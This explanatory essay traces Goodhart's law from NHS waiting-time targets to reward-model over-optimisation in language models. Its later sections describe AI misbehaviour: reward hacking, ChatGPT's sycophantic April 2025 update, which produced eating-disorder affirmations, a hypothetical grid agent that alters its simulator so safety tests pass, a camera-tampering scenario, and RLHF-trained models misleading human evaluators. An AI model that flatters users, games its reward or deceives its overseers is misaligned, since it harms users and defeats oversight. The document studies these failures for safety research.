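Total waiting time is also a proxy for survival. If a patient's heart has stopped, the first few minutes matter far more than later ones. The move would be worthwhile if each minute saved for the ten patients in town did more than about 6.7 times as much good as a minute lost for the twenty in the villages (100 / 15 ≈ 6.7). An eight-minute limit could sensibly give early minutes extra weight, but it gives the trust a reason to move its crews whether or not the move is medically justified.

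### Comparing England with Scotland

None of this shows that patients would have been better off without targets. To find out, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service. Scotland also had a target, a maximum wait of 12 months for planned treatment, but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or tie managers' jobs to them.

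To remove any trend that the two countries shared, the researchers subtracted the change in Scotland between the late 1990s and 2000 to 2004 from the change in England over the same period. The proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England. For waits of over 12 months, the difference was about 2 to 3 points in two of the three data sets, which is a large effect because few people had waited that long to begin with. The estimates shrank when the researchers adjusted for staff numbers, but they still showed a greater improvement in England.

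The two governments compiled their published waiting lists differently, so Propper and her co-authors also used records that hospitals complete when patients go home. Neither government used these records to check performance against the targets, so nobody had a reason to falsify them to meet the targets, and they could help show whether falsified lists explained the improvement. They still showed a relative fall of about 6 points in waits of over six months. However, the downward trend in England was less clear in these records than in the published lists, which is some reason for caution.

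Scotland's published figures were misleading too. They left out people who had turned down an appointment, for example, or whose condition doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 the figures excluded 28% of the people waiting. Without them, almost nobody in Scotland appeared to have waited over 12 months, but under England's counting rules Scotland would have missed its target. So a government's figures can be unreliable even if it doesn't threaten its managers.

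The comparison covers only planned hospital treatment, where the gains seem to have been real. It doesn't show whether ambulance patients benefited. It also can't separate the effect of the targets from that of publishing results or threatening managers, because England introduced all three together. The data could not reveal side effects either, though OHE (2016) reports that a follow-up study found no decline in the quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions. Those measures would probably have missed the harm to the eye patients, who lost their sight.

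A gamed target can therefore still be better than one that nobody enforces. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* that targets may work where people largely agree that performance needs to improve. There was probably such agreement in England, where few people would have defended an 18-month wait.

### Targets since the star ratings

The government published its last star ratings in July 2005, as Bevan and Hood (2006) note in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, but the NHS has kept many targets. In 2017 it replaced the eight-minute limit. For the most serious calls, ambulance services now have to arrive within seven minutes on average, and within 15 minutes nine times out of ten. An average depends on how late the late ambulances are. In the worked example, moving the crews would have made the average wait 0.85 minutes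 longer, so the trust would have had less reason to do it.

NHS England's planning guidance for 2025/26 asked hospitals to deal with at least 78% of emergency patients within four hours by March 2026. It also set a target average response time of 30 minutes for the second most serious group of ambulance calls, which includes suspected strokes. For 2026/27 these targets became 82% and 25 minutes. In September 2025 the government began publishing league tables of trusts, which put managers under some of the same public pressure as the star ratings did.

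### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A manager who moves ambulances into town may sincerely believe that the service has improved. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, or acting as though a measure were the thing it is supposed to represent. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, tested it in two experiments on how firms pay managers to carry out a strategy. Managers tended to treat the measure as the strategy, but did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same aim.

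Surrogation differs from cheating because the manager has no sense of doing anything wrong. Staff who change 8.5 minutes to 7.9 know the true time, so the threat of an audit might deter them. It would not deter a manager who equates a higher percentage with a better ambulance service. The experiments support the idea that surrogation is a real tendency, but they can't show how much NHS behaviour it explains.

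In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a similar change in people's own values. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends, expecting museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily totals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

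Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's other examples include grade averages, citation rates and likes on social media. A number has an advantage because it is easier to reason with and defend to other people than a vaguer value. For example, a walker on holiday can say exactly how many steps they fell short of a target, but can't measure how far the day fell short of a good holiday with the same precision.

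Nobody paid the friends to walk, and their step counts may have been accurate. Nguyen's objection is that people normally adjust their values in light of their own experience, but in value capture they leave this to whoever designed the measure and end up with values "off the rack". In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen also includes people whose values are still forming. The process may be harder to notice in them. A trainee manager who has only heard good care described as a percentage, for example, has no earlier idea of good care to compare with the percentage.

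Value capture goes further than surrogation because it changes what a person values. A manager who confuses the percentage with good care still wants good care, and might change course after meeting the patients in the villages, but someone whose values have changed may see nothing to correct. However, Nguyen's evidence is mostly examples, and a step count can also help a person who already wanted to walk more.

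### Pressure without intent

John and colleagues argue that proxies come under pressure to diverge from their goals even if nobody cheats or gets confused. They expect this pressure whenever two conditions hold. First, people (or anything else subject to selection) gain or lose according to their scores on the proxy. Second, the system is complex enough that some actions affect the proxy and the goal differently.

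An ambulance trust meets both conditions. Buying more ambulances helps patients and improves the trust's score. Reaching remote villages a few minutes sooner also helps patients, but doesn't improve the score. The trust can also improve its score by altering the records, which doesn't help patients. A trust under pressure to raise its score tends to use the easiest methods, which often do little for patients.

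Selection can have the same effect even if no manager intends it. Suppose managers decide where to station their crews by habit, without thinking about the target. If the government promotes managers with high scores and dismisses those with low ones, the managers who remain will mostly be those who favour stationing crews in towns, and they will take that habit to their next trust.

John and colleagues give an example from biology. A mother opossum may bear more young than she has teats, and in one observation 18 newborns raced for 13. Those that don't get a teat die. Speed serves as a test of a newborn's health, but selection has produced newborns with exceptionally strong forearms, which help them reach a teat but develop at the expense of the rest of their bodies.

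The claim is about a pressure, which other forces may hold in check. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and have to change or close. A public hospital usually isn't forced to change or close in this way, so a bad measure can last longer there. John and colleagues also acknowledge that rigorous testing is still needed for their claim that divergence becomes more likely as systems become more complex.

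In one of the 20 commentaries published with their article, Bruce Burns argues that the problem is often a conflict of aims, not the proxy. A hospital may have its doctors decide how to treat a heart attack by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. This crude rule can work well because the doctors also want their patients to live. Similarly, rat tails might have been a reasonable measure if the people of Hanoi had cared as much about getting rid of rats as the officials did. Burns concludes that the solution may be to bring people's goals closer together instead of looking for a better measure.

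This fits the altered ambulance times well, but it doesn't fit the heart drugs, because the doctors who prescribed them already wanted their patients to survive. John and colleagues agree that shared aims help where they exist, but reply that in many cases, such as the opossums, there are no intentions to align.

Another commentator, Peter Nonacs, denies that the opossums are an example of proxy failure. A newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so selection should favour the best balance between strong arms and later survival. That balance would also give its mother the most grandchildren. John and colleagues reply that if all newborns had smaller arms, each would have the same chance of winning a teat as it does now, so the strength is partly wasted. They add that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whose goal it is judged against.

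That answer makes the theory more flexible but harder to test. If the eight-minute target was meant to produce good figures for ministers, it succeeded. To say it failed, one has to specify another goal, such as saving lives, and measure that separately. Someone who chooses the goal after seeing the results can nearly always find a failure.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Choi and her co-authors found some experimental evidence that using several measures reduces surrogation. But trusts gamed the star ratings even though these drew on about 50 kinds of target. To rank trusts, a government has to combine its measures into a single score, and John and colleagues point out that people can then game the combination. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion. An extra measure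 is most useful when it covers something the others leave out. Adding the average response time to the eight-minute target would expose the move into town, but adding a seven-minute target would not.

Audits can find gaming. In 2002 public auditors made spot checks on waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three of them. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits, partly because people on the spot know things that the figures don't show. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. This is good evidence that visits uncover problems, but it doesn't show how much the prospect of an unannounced visit deters people from creating them.

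The case for vague criteria rests mostly on argument. Bevan and Hood compare such criteria to speed cameras, because drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is switched on or exactly what speed will trigger it. A government could likewise keep some details of its assessment secret until the year was over. The biologist David Haig, another of the commentators, thinks that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. But he also sees that hidden criteria make it easier for the judge to be unfair. Students who demand a detailed marking scheme are protecting themselves against a biased teacher, even if they can also use the scheme to get a good mark with less learning.

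People's view of the rules may also affect whether they game a target. In an experiment that José-Miguel Fernández-Dols describes in his commentary, participants could earn money they didn't deserve by misreporting a coin toss, but they did not do so when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. A government that keeps its criteria vague to make a target harder to game may therefore make people more inclined to game it.

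Economic theory suggests that when people can distort a measure, the best contract ties less reward to it, which may be why so many employers pay a fixed wage. Weaker incentives would have given English managers less reason to alter records or delay follow-up appointments. But in Scotland, where incentives were weaker, long waits did not fall as much.

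## Optimising a learned reward model

Promoting NHS managers with high scores could move ambulances into towns even if no manager was trying to beat the target. Developers of language models also select for high scores, but much more intensively. They may generate thousands of answers to one question and keep only the highest-scoring one. This lets them measure how a proxy fails as optimisation pressure rises.

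### How comparisons become a score

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and produces a single number. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

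P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The network can then score answers that nobody has rated.

There are two main ways to use the score. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as the reward and adjust the language model itself. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, so that training maximises

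average score − β × D

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different the two models are. If the starting model gives an answer with probability Q and the new model gives it with probability P, then

D = Σ P × log(P / Q)

where the sum covers all possible answers. D is 0 if the models behave identically, and grows as the new model gives more answers that the old one rarely gave.

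Here V is how good an answer really is, and M is the score the reward model gives it. They can differ because the reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and because the choices themselves are imperfect. People may prefer an answer that only looks right or that flatters them. Flattery became a problem in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the failure precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and they treated its scores as V. The experiment had four steps:

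1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The scores of these models were M.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against one of the small models, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

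As optimisation pressure increased, V rose at first and then fell, while M continued to rise. Gao and his co-authors measured the pressure by d, the square root of the divergence D from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, D is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 0.8 for the best of 4 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Counting V as 0 for the starting model, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: V = d(a − bd)

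Reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b log d)

Here a measures how quickly V improves at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. As an invented example, suppose the first curve has a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| d | Answers per question (n) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

V peaks at d = 2.5 and has lost all of its gain at d = 5. The second curve bends more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to 0 at about d = 7.4.

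The researchers chose the form of the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. They caution that d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to reach the same score.

Larger proxies could be optimised further before they failed, because b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A smaller b makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In the worked example, halving b to 0.1 would move the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and double the gain. More comparisons also gave a higher V and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

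V peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, and the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

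√ min(log C, D)

where C is the number of comparisons and D is how far developers let the model move. If D is the smaller term, the developers are wasting data. If log C is the smaller term, they have moved further than their data can justify.

In the experiments, the highest V closely followed the square root of log C, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Extra comparisons therefore bring diminishing returns, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log C by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log C fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

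Both experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and a gold model. A real reward model also learns the mistakes of the people who labelled its data, so these curves probably understate the problem.

### Why the winner disappoints

The simplest reason for a gap between M and V is that choosing answers by M favours those whose errors happen to raise their scores. Suppose that M = V + error, where V and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average M of about 4.6.

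Only half of that score is real. In this model,

average V for a given M = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

so the winner's V is about 2.3 on average. This is regressional failure. Developers who took the score at face value would be disappointed, but they would still have a much better answer than a random one, whose V averages 0. Further selection also keeps helping. The best of a million answers scores about 6.9, and its V is about 3.4.

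Gao and his co-authors point out that regressional failure of this kind cannot explain their results, because it never makes V fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

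### Why the tails decide

Whether a very high score is worth having depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a V of about 5 and an error of about 5, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A very high score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from a large error combined with a large V.

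Suppose V is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. This error has a variance of only 0.75, so by that measure the proxy looks better than before.

| Score M | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 is almost all error, and the answer is hardly better than a random one. High scores are also much easier to find, with about one answer in 1,000 scoring above 10, compared with about one in a trillion when the error is normal.

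In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several cases in which the error is independent of V. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when further selection is harmful.

- If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, V rises to a plateau and stays there. This is the weak form.
- If V and the error are both normal, V keeps rising, although M slowly becomes less informative about which of the top scorers is best.
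- If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with finite variance, V rises, then falls, and finally returns to the average of unselected options. This is the strong form.
- If V and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail.

They derive a rule of thumb from the third case. Even if M and V have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule is too strict for light-tailed errors, and when V itself has a heavy tail, selection can become much narrower before it does harm.

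A penalty on divergence does not necessarily help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging from it arbitrarily little. In the example above, about one answer in a billion scores over 1,000. A model that gave such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise the average score by about 15 at a divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gave answers scoring over a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the average would rise by the same amount and the divergence would be about 0.0003. Its users would see almost no improvement, because nearly all its answers would be unchanged.

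This result holds whether or not the error is independent of V, but the reassuring result requires independence. If V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises V without limit.

Kwa and his co-authors also examined two public reward models. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible answers. If OpenAI's reward models were light-tailed too, heavy tails don't explain why V fell in the experiments by Gao and his co-authors. Kwa and his co-authors think V probably fell because the errors were not independent of V.

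### Errors that depend on quality

Even normally distributed errors can do great damage if the scores of bad answers vary more than those of good ones. Suppose half of all answers are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = 0. The errors average 0 for both, but have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones.

| Keep only answers that score above | Share that are good |
|---|---|
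| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |

Mild selection helps, but a threshold of 2 does no better than choosing at random, and a threshold of 4 does much worse. With independent errors, strong selection at worst returns V to its average, but here it drives V below average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove, by constructing an example, that V can fall without bound even when the error has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every value of V.

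Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define the possible outcomes more finely.

| Form | What happens as selection on M increases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | V reaches its maximum, and M stays informative | V has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
| Benign | V reaches its maximum, but M stops being informative among the top scorers | V and the error are both normal |
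| Weak | V stays below its maximum | V has an upper limit and the error is exponential |
| Strong | V falls to its minimum | Large errors occur mainly on bad options |

The new definition of "strong" is stricter than the one from 2024, which included cases where the goal rises and then falls back to its average. Those cases now count only as weak.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the benign result still holds when V and the error are dependent, provided they are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Their strong result is a single constructed example, in which V is exponential and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is small. Surprisingly, V falls faster in this example if the error has a lighter tail. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a proxy is from the weight of the error's tail alone.

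Real reward models seem to fail less often than the theorems allow. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied best-of-n selection on problems with checkable answers, so V was whether the answer was right. Across 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 answers to each question, failures at the top of the score range were rare and all occurred in code generation.

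In a separate test, a reward model failed clearly when it had to score mathematics answers without seeing the question. Accuracy peaked when the model picked the best of 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it picked the best of 256.

Gui and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests of reward models can miss such failures. When best-of-n selection chooses from 64 answers, about half of its choices come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still do badly on the ones that best-of-n selection returns. Good results up to some n also don't guarantee good results at a larger n.

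### Divergence in reasoning models

Researchers still find the same pattern in newer models trained to reason or search. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's training reward held at 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, so developers watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

Some developers replace the reward model with a signal from the language model itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two such signals: the model's confidence in its answer, and agreement with the most common answer among 16 attempts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics under both, although its reward rose. Only a model already specialised in mathematics avoided failure under prolonged training. Agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness when a model is usually right,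 but training can also increase agreement on a wrong answer.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately built a bad proxy to study how it would fail. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7%. The model had mostly stopped giving answers, and the share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

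Judging by the training logs, the responses probably ran out of room for an answer. They were limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the answer was supposed to come at the end. The reward kept increasing with length past that limit, so the responses grew until they filled it. This is extremal failure in a very simple proxy. It is weak evidence of how often learned reward models fail, because the researchers designed the score by hand and did not include a term for correctness.

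### How much a capable optimiser would need to know

If a proxy breaks under strong optimisation, developers might try to make it accurate enough to survive. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that this can take an enormous amount of information. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Let s be the lowest acceptable average V, and u roughly the V that would result if the same agent pursued an arbitrary goal. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome on purpose. For the result to be acceptable, the score must contain at least this many bits of information about V:

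(1/p) × [ s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u)) ]

With the invented values s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number in the billions, whereas Gao and his co-authors used 100,000.

The factor 1/p is large because an outcome here means a whole course of events, and almost all of these are out of reach. The score therefore has to identify very many acceptable alternatives. Marklund and his co-authors describe an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid this once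 they had thought of it, but there would be too many other possibilities to list.

An incapable agent is safe with the same score because it can't bring about anything extreme. Marklund and his co-authors also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some default actions are better than others, then for any nonzero amount of information there is a score and a level of optimisation pressure that do better than acting on no information. A constrained optimiser therefore doesn't need billions of bits, but developers can't learn the right level of pressure from the theorem.

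The main theorem makes strong assumptions. V must be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and the values of different outcomes must be independent of each other, so that learning that one blackout is bad tells you nothing about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and his co-authors extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p would often remain small. But real-world values are also related across groups. The bound also counts information from every source, and a reward model built from a language model may already contain a lot of information about what people value. The theorem gives good reason to think that patching a score one loophole at a time will not be enough, but it doesn't show how close existing reward models are to the danger.

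### Limiting the pressure

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before V falls. This requires a measure of V independent of the proxy, since M usually keeps rising after V peaks. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it, and found that the limit helped in the few cases that needed one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tunes how strongly to select, and reports clear improvements over ordinary best-of-n selection. Both methods work best where developers can check answers, as in mathematics. Developers most need a reward model for tasks like giving advice, where answers are harder to check.

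Penalising distance is common, but the evidence that it does more than early stopping is weak. In experiments by Gao and his co-authors, a KL penalty raised M for a given distance without measurably improving V. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the harm from errors in the proxy grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty, so a small change in the penalty can greatly change the harm.

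A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence would deal better with rare, extreme answers. This divergence grows with P²/Q, so it penalises a model heavily for making a very rare answer common. In the earlier example, giving billion-to-one answers 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000. However, this caution also discourages a model from giving rare answers that are truly excellent. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the caution to the spread of scores for each question, and reports better results than with a fixed rule. The spread of scores is only indirect evidence about the reward model's errors, though.

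An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores. If four models have independent errors of variance 1, averaging cuts the error variance to 0.25, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has a V of about 2.9 instead of 2.3. Averaging does not remove an error that all four share, such as a preference for long answers, and reward models trained on similar data are likely to share many errors. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. A related method, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives less weight to answers whose scores seem unreliable.

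Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now scores. Gao and his co-authors calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b × d × log k to the final V if every round followed the same curve. On their interpretation, this would reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure, because new data can keep the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, but selection would still favour answers that it overrates by chance.

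A more unusual remedy is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. If developers choose at random from the top 1% of a model's answers, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. A disastrous answer that the model would otherwise give once in a million tries will appear at most once in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

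In the earlier example with normal errors, a random choice from the top 1% has an average V of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. With heavy-tailed errors, the random choice averages about 0.7, compared with 0.4. Developers who don't know which kind of error they face may reasonably accept the lower average under normal errors to get the higher one under heavy-tailed errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly proves that an agent that picks at random among high-reward states loses little if false rewards affect only a small fraction of all states.

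Quantilisation works only if most of the top answers are sound. If more than 1% of a model's answers have scores that are far too high, the top 1% may consist entirely of those answers. Developers also need a starting model they can trust and a way to decide how selective to be. Demski and Garrabrant caution that being more selective will seem to improve performance even as the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly without warning.

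## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Gao and his co-authors could see where over-optimisation began because their gold model gave every answer's true score. OpenAI had no equivalent in April 2025, when it trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' approval. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them when it is not accurate or good for them. OpenAI explained the episode in two statements. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, named after the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, is short. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

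### What changed in training

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published rules, and that users like. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each of these reward signals gets.

The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about its users, and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

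Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two changes each move a quarter of the weight in the training reward to approval, training still favours the honest answer after either change alone, but favours flattery after both.

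### Which tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

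OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust its figures or a few people's unease. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests are based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. The testers' unease was more informative because nobody had trained the model to prevent it. The live rats without tails in Hanoi were useful evidence for the same reason.

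### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

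By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Two ways to win approval

Most of the proxies in earlier cases were physical, such as tails or heartbeats. Approval is a belief, so a model can raise it either by giving a better answer or by making the judge think the answer is better than it is.

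Suppose that a share c of a model's answers are right, and that judges approve right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share they approve is

c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 50% of the answers are right (c), and judges approve 90% of the right answers (t) and 40% of the wrong ones (f). Judges then approve 65% of all answers. Training could raise this to 70% by making 60% of the answers right, or by leaving accuracy unchanged and making wrong answers convincing enough that judges approve half of them. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

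Unlike a heart monitor counting beats, a person rating answers may be swayed by flattery without noticing. Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with excessive length as surface features that correlate with high ratings but don't make an answer better.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an extreme case while working at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that are too complicated for people to operate. The system works as follows:

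1. It considers many possible sequences of actions.
2. For each one, it predicts what the vault's camera will show.
3. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
4. The system carries out the sequence with the best predicted judgement.

Some sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the footage looks the same, the score is the same. This is like the candle under the sensor, except that here the system needs to manipulate only the owner's evidence, not its own.

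Installing more cameras would help, and Christiano and his co-authors think it sensible. They don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the cameras, and because owners who must keep adding cameras to guard against their own security system are already in danger.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead suggests training a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as whether a diamond is still there. To predict footage of a fake diamond, the system must in some sense contain the information that the diamond is fake. People would train the reporter by supplying the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

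However, a reporter that reports what the system has worked out would fit those answers just as well as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to see, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If people make any mistakes in the training examples, the second reporter fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

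A sycophantic chatbot resembles the second reporter, except that it matches the beliefs of whoever is asking. It doesn't need to plan this, because training strengthens whatever behavior wins approval.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure both routes to approval. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgements.) They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with a bonus for accuracy. The readers had three minutes for each answer, too little to read the whole passage, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

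| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

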